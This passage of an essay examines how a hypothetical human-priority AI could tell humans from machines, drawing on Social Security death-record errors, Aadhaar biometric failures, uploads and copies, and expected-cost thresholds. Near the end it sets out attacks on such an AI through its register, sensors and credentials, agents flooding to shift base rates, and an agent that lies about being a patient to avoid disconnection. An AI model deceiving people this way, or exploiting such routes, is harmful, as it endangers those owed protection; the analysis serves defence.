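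In the United States, living people are usually recorded as dead by mistake. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays public pensions, keeps the most complete federal list of deaths and shares it with other agencies and outside bodies. A clerk may type the wrong number, or a bank, relative or another agency may send in an incorrect report. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), the agency recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of the people were alive. That is about one in 450, counting only the errors that somebody noticed.

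An error rate of 0.22% is lower than that of any test described so far, but the consequences of an error are severe. The bank may close the person's account, lenders refuse credit, and tax refunds stop. CBS News reported that an 82-year-old man lost his pension and health insurance and needed nearly three weeks to get his record corrected.

The inspector general also reviewed a sample of 175 people to see how the agency corrects such errors. In 78 cases, staff had not documented why the death was on file or why they removed it. If a second false report arrives about one of those people, the clerk who receives it will find no warning that the first was wrong. For two people, the agency had corrected the death record but not updated the payment record to restore their benefits.

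### When officials know the person is alive

In April 2025 the SSA added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records, though it did not believe they had died. The Department of Homeland Security supplied the names, and the SSA's acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, ordered the change, as the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) confirmed in a letter to the Senate. The White House said that "removing the monetary incentive" to stay would encourage immigrants to deport themselves, according to the Associated Press' *What we know about the Social Security Administration* (2025).

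The legal status of these people is in dispute, though nothing in the dispute bears on whether they were alive. According to Fortune (2025), they had held parole, a temporary permission that generally lasted two years and allowed them to work. The government had just ended it, but the Associated Press described them as being in the country legally. A White House official said they were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*. In a letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2025) and other senators objected that the group included children and people in their 70s and 80s.

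The agency took them off the death records in early June. Later that month it gave their files a different mark, which shows that the number's holder has no current immigration status. That mark may be just as unwelcome, but it describes what the government believes, so someone who disputes it can argue about their immigration status rather than whether they are alive.

A former SSA official, Jeremiah Schofield, later described a much larger plan, to mark 2.7 million people as dead. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) summarises his account. He says that a member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, expected the hardship either to drive people out of the country or to make them go to a Social Security office to complain. Staff there would then send them to immigration officers for detention. The present commissioner,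 Frank Bisignano, told Congress that the agency had not added living people to the file since he arrived and had no plans to. His denial does not contradict the April listing, which happened under Dudek.

Deliberate reclassification and error need different remedies. An office that has listed a living person as dead by mistake will usually correct the record when he comes in with a passport. If officials knew he was alive when they listed him, neither a passport nor more accurate data will help, and under the plan that Schofield describes, he would be caught when he came in. Uttar Pradesh falls between these cases, because the relative and the bribed official knew the truth but other officials may have trusted the record in good faith.

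A bank that reads "deceased" in the file can't tell which of these things happened. The first section described this danger, where a program reads a stored verdict without access to the reasons for it. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* calls the April listing equivalent to a "financial death". The listing had this effect because thousands of institutions act on the field automatically. If a human-priority AI took its list of living humans from such a register, anyone who could edit the register could remove a person from the AI's protection without changing the AI.

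### Fallbacks and the burden of proof

How much a rejection harmed someone depended largely on what they could do next. India's official fallbacks are good. In 2018, the Supreme Court allowed Aadhaar to be used for benefits only if there was an alternative. NDTV's *अगर अंगूठा न लगे या तकनीकी समस्या आ जाए* (2026) lists the food department's advice for people whose thumbprint fails. They can use a code sent to their phone, an iris scan or the fingerprint of a relative on the same card, or the dealer can record the sale by hand in a register.

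Mint's *Govt issues notification on PM CARES scholarship* (2026) describes the fallback rules for a children's scholarship. If one biometric check fails, staff must offer another or a one-time code wherever feasible. If those are impossible too, staff may confirm offline that the Aadhaar number is genuine, for example with a signed QR code. A child without an Aadhaar number can show other documents to a named officer. This last provision matters most because it makes a particular person responsible for deciding.

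Such rules can fail at the ration shop. Someone with no phone, or with an old number on file, can't receive a code. The shop may not have an iris scanner, and a widow who lives alone has no relative on her card who could take the test for her. The last option is the handwritten register, but the dealer may be busy or dishonest, or may fear that officials will hold it against him if he gives out grain without a scan. If he sends her away, she can complain to the district food officer or call a helpline, but she has no grain in the meantime.

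In all these cases the rejected person has to prove that the system is wrong, and often has to pay to do so. CAG found that in 2018–19 residents made more than 73% of 30.4 million biometric updates voluntarily, at their own expense, because their biometrics were faulty. The auditor concluded that the data UIDAI first captured had not been good enough to establish uniqueness, so residents were paying to fix a problem the system had partly caused.

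How quickly the record was corrected depended on who handled the appeal. The American pensioner could go to an office that had nothing to gain from keeping him listed as dead. The agency also gives people in his position a letter to show to banks and other bodies, so they don't have to prove to each one that they are alive. In Uttar Pradesh, officials would have exposed a colleague by correcting the record, and Bihari suspects that the state still hides some cases to protect the guilty.

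### From ration shops to AI

These cases can't show how often an AI would mistake a human for a machine. Everyone involved agreed that the customers, landowners and immigrants were human. The disputes were about which human someone was, whether she was alive or what she was owed. A fingerprint reader that rejects a bricklayer has only failed to confirm which person he is.

The mix of those being tested would also differ. Almost everyone who puts a finger on a ration dealer's machine is an honest customer, so most refusals are mistakes. An AI that answers messages from strangers online might hear from far more bots than people, and then most of its refusals could be correct. It would have more reason than the dealer to trust a failed test, but this would not help the people it wrongly refused.

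Human staff could also see that a record was wrong. The dealer in Jharkhand knew that the old people in front of him were hungry villagers, and the officials who told Bihari to forget the matter could see that he was alive. This didn't always help, but it made a remedy possible where the rules and incentives allowed one. An AI that knows a stranger only through text and a database field couldn't see such errors, so a rejected person would need another way to reach someone who could.

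## Hybrids and uploads: what the tests would say

Ration machines and death registers rejected people who were obviously human. Some tests also reject hybrids, meaning humans who rely on machines for part of their body, senses, speech or thinking, although nobody disputes that they are human. Uploads, hypothetical people whose minds run on computers as emulations of human brains, are a harder case because people could agree on every fact about an upload and still disagree about whether it was human.

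### Eyes that a scanner can't read

World's Orb needs two irises with a readable texture. Hackaday's *The World ID Orb And The Question Of What Defines A Person* lists several reasons a person might not have them, including injury, birth defects, inflammation (often from the herpes simplex virus) and botched cosmetic surgery. An artificial iris restores some control over the light entering the eye, but it lacks the layered fibres that iris software reads, so Hackaday expects people who have one to fail any iris scan.

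That is an inference from how the scans work, not from a trial on the Orb. The software might instead accept the artificial texture as that of an ordinary eye. Two patients fitted with the same model could then look like one person, and the Orb would turn the second away as a duplicate.

Routine surgery can also interfere with iris scans. Hackaday cites a 2019 study by Nigam and colleagues in which significantly fewer scans matched after cataract operations. Someone who enrolled before such an operation might therefore be unable to recover their World ID after it.

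Iris recognition can work on people who are blind, according to Biometric Update, because the software reads the iris and doesn't test vision. The Orb could therefore accept a blind man who can't solve any picture puzzle. It could also reject a woman who solves them easily but has artificial irises. A passport office would probably accept both, since it relies on their birth records.

Hackaday thinks only the brain ties a body to a particular person, but accepts iris scans as a passable approximation until somebody can scan living brains safely. On this view, if two people swapped brains, each would still be herself in an unfamiliar body, but the Orb would recognise the bodies and mix the two people up. The mix-up wouldn't matter for proving that someone is human, because both people are, but it would matter for votes and property.

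### Speech through a decoder

In 2024 Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for speech, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that controls speaking. When he tried to talk, software estimated which speech sounds he intended, language models turned the sounds into the most likely words, and the system spoke them in a synthetic copy of his former voice. It got 97.5% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000, and he held conversations at about 32 words a minute.

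An Orb should pass him if someone takes him to one, because the implant doesn't change his eyes. He would also pass any check of his papers, and people who know him could vouch for him.

He is more likely to fail tests of how he communicates. In Maleki and colleagues' timed test, people had between 5 and 30 seconds for tasks such as reading a phrase aloud. At 32 words a minute, he can say 16 words in 30 seconds but fewer than three in 5 seconds. Software that screens for artificial speech could also reject him, because his voice is artificial.

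His writing would lack typing errors, which were among the best signs of being human that Zhao and colleagues found. The decoder picks whole words from a list, so it sometimes picks the wrong word but never misspells one. It also tends to pick likely words, which early AI detectors treated as evidence of a machine. Tests that rely on these signs are likely to wrongly reject people who have no simpler way to speak.

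Many people let software compose part of what they say. In 2014 Intel said that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also had ALS, had to type fewer than 20% of the characters in his messages, because software trained on his writing predicted the rest. Newer programs can turn a few keywords into a whole reply. An AI that judged by who typed most of the characters would have classed Hawking as a machine. Asking who supplied the ideas, which Desai and colleagues treat as a separate question, works better, at least while the person still chooses what to say. If she lets the program reply for her and doesn't read what it writes, she has delegated to an ordinary AI agent, and the listener learns little about what she wants.

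Ohlhaver and colleagues expect neural interfaces to make such cases more common. They predict that the distinction between keeping out bots and keeping out humans who act like bots "will blur more, if not collapse". It will probably blur, since whoever maintains a decoder could in principle change what its user appears to say, but "collapse" is too strong. The man in the trial could tell when a word was wrong and say so, while many of Idena's workers could not do the same for their votes.

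### Human cells that can't apply

Some human tissue is not part of a person who could take a test. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues grew brain cells on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some cultures came from human stem cells and others from mice. The chip stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was and used their activity to move the paddle. Within minutes the cultures kept the ball in play for longer than control set-ups did.

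One culture had about 800,000 neurons, several times as many as a fruit fly but only about one for every 100,000 in a human brain. It would fail every test described so far, because it can't read, talk or look into a camera, and it has no birth record. Almost everyone would call these results correct.

A genetic test would give the wrong answer here because the cells in the dish contain human DNA. An AI that treated human DNA as proof of a human would then be obliged to protect the dish, and perhaps to give it a vote. The species definition that Clarke quotes avoids this error because a dish of cells, like a blood sample, is not a member of *Homo sapiens*. But that definition refers to whole organisms, which makes it harder to apply to people who lose their bodies.

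### What an upload would be

The standard account of uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way. In the report's terms, a simulation copies a system's outward results, while an emulation also copies the internal causes that produce them.

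They make this precise in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. The brain moves to its next state by a rule f and produces output by a rule g:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A program has its own state X(t) and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same series of inputs. A simulation is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. If a child multiplies by adding repeatedly, a program that looks up the answers in a stored table only simulates her, while one that also adds repeatedly emulates her.

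This strict definition is too demanding for a brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a model that behaves within the range expected of the original under the same noise. In their terms, a *mind emulation* is detailed enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a *person emulation* reproduces one particular mind. The uploads discussed here are person emulations.

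No such upload exists. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says a brain model needs accurate wiring, hormones and the changes that come with learning, among other things, and no existing model of any animal's brain has them all. The closest attempt at a human brain, at Fudan University in 2024, simulated 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers had partly guessed the wiring from an MRI scan.

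The Asimov Press essay forecasts that a human emulation is likely within the next few decades. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, puts emulations, if anyone ever builds them, in the distant future or after the arrival of human-level AI.

### One upload, every test

Suppose Ana, who got a credential from her province in the earlier example, dies, and technicians scan and emulate her brain. Researchers can currently map a brain's wiring only after death, because they have to preserve the brain chemically and cut it into very thin slices, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The technicians connect the emulation to the internet and to a simulated body with eyes and hands.

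The upload should solve picture puzzles about as well as Ana did. It might do better than an AI agent on sites that also check mouse movements, because the signals to its simulated hand would come from a copy of her motor system. Its speed matters more, because at the pace of the Fudan simulation, an answer that took Ana five seconds would take ten minutes, and every timed puzzle would expire.

Faster hardware causes the opposite problem. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) says that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times normal speed, the two minutes of an Idena session would feel like 33 hours. In Maleki and colleagues' scheme, human bodies and brains limit a person to perhaps three puzzles per time window, but one such upload could solve 3,000 and keep 3,000 accounts active.

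In conversation the upload would probably pass too. It would make Ana's typing errors and tell her stories, and its text would not contain the statistical traces of a language model that detectors check for. A model given enough of her writing might identify the upload as Ana. Her friends might vouch for it after a long call, although some would refuse because they knew she had died.

The Orb would reject the upload because it has no eyes to scan. A technician could build a robot head with copies of Ana's irises, but the Orb has sensors designed to detect such fakes. If the sensors failed and Ana had enrolled while she was alive, the search would report a duplicate. The upload would also fail the 2017 party's test because it has no body to bring into the room.

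Ana's credential works differently, because after enrolment a service usually checks only a key. The same is true of World ID, which Biometric Update describes as establishing whether someone is human and unique, but not whether they are who they say they are. If Ana's family gives the upload access to the key on her phone, it can log in everywhere she could. A service could not distinguish this from an AI agent continuing to use her key after her death.

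This lasts until somebody checks again, and a repeated check helps against uploads only if it involves the body. A province that requires Ana to appear in person, or compares her name with the register of deaths, will let the credential lapse. But Idena had its users solve new puzzles every one to three weeks, and the upload could pass those indefinitely.

Like Lal Bihari, the upload would face officials who insist that the speaker in front of them is dead. Bihari could show that the record was false. Ana's entry would be accurate about her body, so the upload would have to argue that the death of her body was the wrong thing to record.

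### A thousand copies

Software can be copied exactly, so suppose the technicians run 1,000 copies of the upload at once, each in its own simulated room. A human-priority AI that has to give every human in Ana's town one equal share must then decide how many claimants she counts as.

The answer depends on what the rule follows. The table also covers a gentler scan, which nobody has invented, that leaves Ana alive.

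| What the rule counts | Claimants if Ana's body died | Claimants if her body survived |
|---|---|---|
| Living human bodies | 0 | 1 |
| Keys | 1, for whoever can use her key | 1, for whoever can use her key |
| Original enrolments | 1, for all the copies together | 1, for Ana and the copies together |
| Running minds | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Suppose the town has 99 other people and $1 million to distribute, and Ana's body has died. If the AI counts bodies, each neighbour gets $10,101 and the copies get nothing. If it counts keys or enrolments, there are 100 shares of $10,000, and the 1,000 copies can split theirs for $10 each. If it counts running minds, there are 1,099 shares of about $910. The copies receive roughly $910,000 and hold 91% of the votes, although 100 copies would have been enough to outvote everyone else.

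The key rule is the easiest to enforce because the cryptography enforces it automatically. In the toy example, Ana's secret number was 6 and her tag at the discussion forum was 16. All 1,000 copies have the same secret, so they all produce the tag 16, and the forum opens only one account for them. The forum doesn't have to decide whether they are one person or many. But it would open the same account for a thief with her phone, and if one copy is banned for breaking the rules, the other 999 are banned too.

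A rule that follows the original enrolment gives Ana's place to her successors, even if someone steals the key. Somebody then has to decide who her successors are and how they should agree on a vote. That might be manageable in the first week, when they think alike. After 50 years apart, some may have married, changed their politics or stopped speaking to each other, and making them share a single vote would look like denying the vote to almost all of them.

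Counting bodies avoids these disputes but gives no votes to a thousand beings who each remember living in the town. Counting running minds includes them all, but it also lets anyone with enough hardware win an election by running copies, which they could start on the morning of the vote and switch off that evening.

It isn't even clear what counts as one running mind. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* is about copies that never diverge, because they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. If the 1,000 simulated rooms are identical and the copies all think the same thoughts at the same moment, someone could argue that there is only one mind with 999 backups. That argument would no longer work if each room had a fly that took a different path, so about $900,000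 would depend on what seems like a small difference between the rooms.

*Ideas wanted*, a request for suggestions from the Future of Humanity Institute, asks what happens to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. Idena's founders relied on simultaneous sessions because, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues, one person can only be in one place at a time. But a thousand copies of one person could attend a thousand sessions at once, and each could truthfully claim to have solved its own puzzles.

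Shulman and Bostrom worry mainly about resources. Digital minds could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime, until their wages fell to the cost of running the hardware. People couldn't live on such wages and would need support, but every new digital mind would also have a claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore call claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". An upload may also need much less energy than a human. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

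They argue that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They don't conclude that humans should give way. A sensible approach, they say, would require new institutions and planning about which minds to create. For example, a town could give a copy its own vote after 18 years of separate life, the same wait that most newborns have. That would delay anyone trying to buy an election by making copies, but it wouldn't stop someone willing to wait.

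Whether uploads count as human matters more for a human-priority AI than for most institutions. If the AI counts them as human, it gives them priority too, and they could soon make up most of the beings it serves. Ana's neighbours would still have priority over AI systems, but they would lose almost all of their share of the AI's help.

### Three standards for a right answer

The Orb rejects Ana's upload, and the key check accepts it. To call either result an error, someone has to say what makes a being count, and there are at least three serious proposals.

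**Being a human organism.** On this view, a human is a living member of the species, as in the definition Clarke quotes. The man with the decoder is human, and so is a newborn or a patient in a coma. The upload isn't, no matter how well it remembers Ana. This definition fits the ordinary meaning of the word and presumably what most people would mean if they told an AI to put humans first. It also stops anyone from gaining more claims by copying an upload.

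The usual objection to the organism standard is based on gradual replacement, which Sandberg and Bostrom discuss in an appendix. Suppose surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work. She talks throughout the operation and notices no change. At the start she is a hybrid like the man in the trial, and at the end her whole mind runs on hardware. It seems arbitrary to say that she stopped being human at any particular neuron. But many real differences, such as the one between day and night, lack a sharp boundary. The argument shows that the organism standard is vague about the intermediate stages, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong about the final one.

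**Psychological continuity.** Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as her memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. This explains why most of us would say that people go where their brains go in Hackaday's example. If software can also continue these traits in the right way, Ana survived the scan, and the Orb's rejection of her is as much a mistake as the officials' treatment of Bihari.

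Copying is a problem for this view. If both copies are Ana, then they are the same person, yet they sit in different rooms and have begun to think different thoughts. Derek Parfit used such cases to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival. Each copy can carry on everything Ana cared about in her own future without being identical to her. That is a good answer to whether Ana should fear the scan, but it leaves open how many shares an AI should hand out.

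Continuity is also evidence of who someone is, whereas a human-priority AI has to determine whether they are human. Continuity might show that the upload is Ana, but she may have stopped being human when she lost her body, just as someone can stop being a resident of a town and remain the same person. And a newborn is clearly human, despite having almost no memories or plans to continue.

In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) says Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that we might survive the death of our bodies as emulations. Their 2008 report is more cautious. It puts "digital immortality" in quotation marks and makes it conditional on answering the concerns about identity, which the workshop behind the report deliberately didn't discuss.

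**Moral status regardless of substrate.** Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a third approach in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They argued that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they differ in what they are made of or how they came into existence. On this view, an upload that feels and thinks as Ana did would matter as much as she did, and so would each copy.

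The principle is attractive because it's hard to explain why carbon should count for more than silicon, all else being equal. But the condition about experience is very hard to verify. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves note that engineers could know every part of a brain and still not understand how the parts produce consciousness. The team that built an upload might therefore not know whether it met the condition.

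The principle is also a poor fit for a human-priority AI. It would give equal status to an AI that had never been human, if that AI had the same functions and experiences. Anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to object to the rule that puts humans first, and a better test of humanness wouldn't remove that objection.

The standards give the following answers for the cases so far.

| | Is it a living human organism? | Does it continue a particular human's mind? | Does it have the moral status of a human? |
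|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a speech decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human brain cells on a chip | No | No | Probably not |
| Upload of Ana | No | Yes, if the emulation is faithful | Yes, if it has the same experiences |
| Each of 1,000 copies | No | Yes, at least at first | Yes, on the same condition |
| AI that imitates Ana | No | No | Depends on the AI |

The man with the decoder counts as human under all three standards, so a test that rejects him is wrong. The upload counts under some standards but not others, and no test can settle which standard is right. Suppose an AI knows everything an instrument could reveal, including that Ana's body is dead and that the emulation faithfully copies her brain's internal workings and holds her key. Someone who accepts the organism standard will say that no human is present, while someone who accepts the continuity standard will say that Ana is. They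 agree about every measurement, so another one gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

A test's error rate also depends on the standard for who counts as human. Suppose 1,000 uploads visit an Orb and it rejects all of them. Its false rejection rate for this group is 0% under the organism standard, because none of them is human, and 100% if continuity with a human is enough to count as human. Nobody can measure the Orb's accuracy on uploads without first choosing a standard, and the Orb's results can't be used to choose it.

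### An upload and its imitator

Some disagreements about uploads would be factual. A program that claims to be Ana may be an emulation of her brain or a language model that has learned to sound like her, and the continuity standard treats the two very differently.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it couldn't.

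This suggests a test in which Ana's sister asks ten questions about things that only the two of them knew. If an imitator had a one-in-five chance of guessing each answer, it would get all ten right about once in ten million attempts, so ten correct answers would give a close relative strong evidence.

It is much less useful to an AI that meets a stranger, because the AI doesn't know the answers. It also gets weaker as people record more of their lives, since Ana's messages and photographs may contain what her sister thought was private. A careful imitator could claim to have forgotten whatever it didn't know, which would be plausible because the real Ana forgot things too. Nobody alive can check an answer that only Ana knew.

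No interview can detect a good enough imitator. As Sandberg and Bostrom define them, a perfect simulation and a perfect emulation of a brain both give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. The two programs differ only in the rule F that connects one internal state to the next, which an interviewer can't see because they only supply inputs and receive outputs.

Somebody who can look inside a system has a better chance of telling what produces its behaviour. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself, turning towards a smell and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published the code for its brain model, which was based on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, but not the code for the new part, which connected the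 model to the body. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how much of the fly's behaviour came from the brain model.

Troitsky Variant's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, separates what researchers measured in the 2024 model from what they assumed. They measured which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. A machine-learning model predicted whether each contact excites or inhibits, and the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for each cell. When they activated the corresponding neurons in living flies, some of the 2024 model's predictions were right and others were wrong.

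A newer map of the fly's nervous system led to a wave of similar videos, including one of a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them. Most of the demonstrations he could check didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had been trained too closely on a single track and couldn't play others. In some other projects, the behavior came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the wiring map. Mineault could conclude that "we have not uploaded flies" because he examined the code as well as the videos.

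An inspector would need the same access to Ana's upload, and the company that runs it might refuse. The inspector would also need to know how faithful a copy has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and report that the field has no standard criteria for judging it. Researchers usually compare a model with recordings from the living brain. Ana's brain is in slices, so the inspector would have only whatever recordings someone made before Ana died.

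If the inspector found a language model and no emulation, she could conclude that Ana had not survived in this program, and Ana's family would no longer have that reason to pay for the hardware. She would not have shown that the program has no experiences. If it does, switching it off might wrong the program, though not Ana.

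## How an AI should act on an uncertain test

A human-priority AI often has to decide how to treat a stranger before anyone can establish whether the stranger is human. Its evidence may be a puzzle score, a credential or a few lines of text, which at best gives it a probability that the claimant (whoever is asking for help, a vote or a share) is human. How high that probability has to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

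Let p be the probability that the claimant is human, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. If the AI treats the claimant as human, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it treats the claimant as a machine, its expected cost is pR. Treating the claimant as human is therefore the cheaper choice when pR is greater than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

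p > A/(A + R).

Suppose the sender of a message claims to be trapped in a flooded house. Sending a boat to a fake address wastes an hour, and ignoring a real person is, say, 99 times as bad. Then A = 1 and R = 99, so the bar is 1%. The AI should send the boat even if it is 95% sure that a program wrote the message.

The bar for a vote is higher. One false vote can cancel one real vote, so a false acceptance is about as bad as turning away a real voter, and the bar is 50%. If thousands of impostors all vote the same way, each does more damage because together they can decide the result. If that makes a false acceptance nine times as bad as turning away a real voter (A = 9, R = 1), the bar is 90%. Shares of a fixed fund have the same problem, since whatever impostors take leaves less for everyone else.

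No single threshold works for both voting and rescue. With a threshold of 1%, nearly 99% of the electorate could be agents. With a threshold of 90%, the AI would leave someone in the flood who had an 80% chance of being human. A register that records only "human: yes" or "human: no" forces every program that reads it to use the same threshold, so it would be safer for the register to include the probability or the evidence behind it. The AI can also postpone some decisions, for example by accepting a vote provisionally and checking the voter before the count, but it has to decide immediately whether to send a rescue boat.

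*When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) proposes several thresholds of evidence for protecting AI systems that might be conscious. Weak evidence that a system has aversive states would oblige its developers to avoid triggering them gratuitously. Stronger evidence would require regular monitoring, and the strongest would require a good justification for any use that harmed the system. Within each level, the system's welfare would count for more as the evidence got stronger. A human-priority AI could grade its duties to possible humans in the same way, though Mikeda doesn't discuss this application.

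The formula doesn't determine A and R, so somebody has to choose them. In *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about beings that may or may not be able to suffer, Birch (2024) warns against a "tyranny of expert values". His example is the advice to close British schools in March 2020. The scientific advisers implicitly judged that the harm to children was smaller than the harm of overfull intensive care units. Birch objects that a small group made this judgement for everyone using its own values, though he doesn't say the judgement was wrong.

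He would give such questions to citizens' panels of at least 150 people, who would deliberate in groups of 10 to 25 and advise the elected legislature. A panel could also bring in members to speak for minorities that a decision affects. If a panel had to set A and R for a human-priority AI, it should presumably bring in people whom the tests tend to reject, such as labourers with worn fingerprints.

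### When most claimants are agents

The probability p depends on who applies as well as on the test. Suppose 1,000 humans and 99,000 AI agents ask a human-priority AI for something, and the AI's test passes 99% of humans and 1% of agents.

| Result | Humans | Agents | Chance that a claimant with this result is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| Fail | 10 | 98,010 | 0.01% |

Passing the test raises the chance that a claimant is human from 1% to 50%. That is more than enough for a rescue but too low for a vote that requires 90%. If the AI divided $1 million equally among those who passed, the agents would get half, each human who passed would get $505 instead of the $1,010 they would have received if no agents had passed, and the ten humans who failed would get nothing.

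Those ten are worse off than the figures for the test suggest, because someone who fails has about one chance in 9,800 of being human. Even the 1% bar would leave them in the flood. The AI should help them only if a false rejection is more than 9,801 times as bad as a false acceptance. That may well be true if a life is at stake and helping takes the AI a few seconds, but it isn't true of every kind of help.

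An operator can also change the base rate by starting more agents. With 9.9 million agents, 99,000 would pass, and a claimant who had passed would have just under a 1% chance of being human. An AI that applied the formula strictly would then stop rescuing people who had passed its test. An attacker could use this to cut people off from help without impersonating anyone in particular.

The AI can limit the damage by estimating a separate base rate for each channel, since a large number of web form submissions is little evidence about a person who comes to the door. Limiting each person to one credential also helps. Adler and colleagues expect this limit to make credentials scarcer on the black market, because people would be reluctant to sell their only one.

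A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. About 980 humans and 10 agents would pass both, so 99% of those left would be human. But the agents may be copies of a few programs. If the 990 agents that passed the first test all run the same program, and it has learned to beat this kind of test, all 990 may pass again.

The AI judging the test may also have copies. If three clerks each wrongly reject 1% of people, and do so independently, the chance that all three reject the same person is one in a million. Three copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes, so the chance that all three wrongly reject someone could be close to 1%. If one copy rejects a person for an unusual way of writing, the others probably will too.

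### Changing the list instead of the AI

Someone who wanted a human-priority AI to neglect a group of people might try to change its values, but its developers presumably guard those. Taking the group off the list of humans could be easier, as the listing of living immigrants as dead suggests. Nobody has reported such an attack on an AI.

An attacker who controlled enrolment could add machines to the list or keep people off it, and one who controlled revocation could remove people already on it. An attacker who controlled the sensor could do both, and the resulting records would look like any others.

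Adler and colleagues note that an issuer may know of weaknesses in its system that nobody else knows about. They also warn that if credentials depend on proprietary hardware, a hostile government that controlled access to the devices might gain control of people's credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how an outsider might take over a single person's credential. An attacker with stolen iris data, and a fake eye good enough to fool the Orb, could ask for a replacement World ID. This would cancel the victim's old one, so the system would count the attacker as human instead of the victim.

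Questioning the AI about its values would reveal nothing wrong in any of these cases, so an audit would also have to cover the register and the sensors. The AI could also be built so that a credential can add protection but losing one can't remove it. An attacker who captured the register could still add fake people to it, but could no longer expose real people to harm by removing them.

### Safeguards that impostors can use

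Having several issuers, as Adler and colleagues prefer, would also reduce the power of any one of them. If three issuers each use a test with the error rates above, their errors are independent, and the AI accepts anyone who passes at least one test, then nearly all 1,000 humans pass, but so do about 2,940 of the 99,000 agents. The chance that someone who passes is human falls from 50% to 25%.

The AI could instead require two passes out of three. Nearly all the humans would still pass, along with only about 30 agents, and no single issuer could admit or exclude anyone. This would work well if the issuers' errors were independent, but issuers that all rely on birth records will all reject a woman whose birth nobody registered, and a forger with one good birth certificate may fool them all.

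The ten humans who failed could appeal, but so could the 98,010 agents. An official who heard 20 appeals a day would need nearly 20 years of working days to hear them all. Requiring appellants to come in person would exclude software, but also people who can't travel. Adler and colleagues recognise a similar conflict over replacing lost credentials. Easy replacement makes theft less rewarding, because the thief soon loses control of the credential, but it can also let one person collect several.

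The AI could also let people keep basic protection when they fail a check. An impostor would then lose nothing by failing and could keep trying for the vote or the money, like a bot at a CAPTCHA that allows retries. Limiting the number of attempts would help only if the AI could recognise an impostor who came back.

### Protecting every plausible claimant

Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Staff assumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. Once she could use a keyboard, she reported that she had been frightened and had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

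Birch begins his book with Bainbridge's case. He proposes that doctors give pain relief to any patient with a disorder of consciousness who shows signs of pain, not only to those with a more hopeful diagnosis. Giving pain relief to someone who feels nothing does little harm, while withholding it from someone like Bainbridge is terrible, so under the formula the threshold for giving it should be very low.

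A human-priority AI could follow the same reasoning and protect every plausible claimant from harm, testing only those who wanted a vote or a share. Adler and colleagues similarly advise keeping vital services open to people without credentials, although neither they nor Birch propose this policy for an AI. Its great advantage is that someone wrongly rejected could lose money or a vote, but not their life. The AI would also use its test mainly where there was time to correct mistakes.

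The policy has little downside only when protection takes few resources and puts others at little risk. Agents can claim to be drowning as easily as people can. If there is one boat and 99,000 false calls, another caller may die because of a wasted trip. A and R are then about equal, so the bar rises to 50% and the AI has to sort real calls from false ones. Protection can also mean leaving someone alone. If an agent attacking a hospital's computers says it is a patient who will die if anyone disconnects it, believing it could do great harm.

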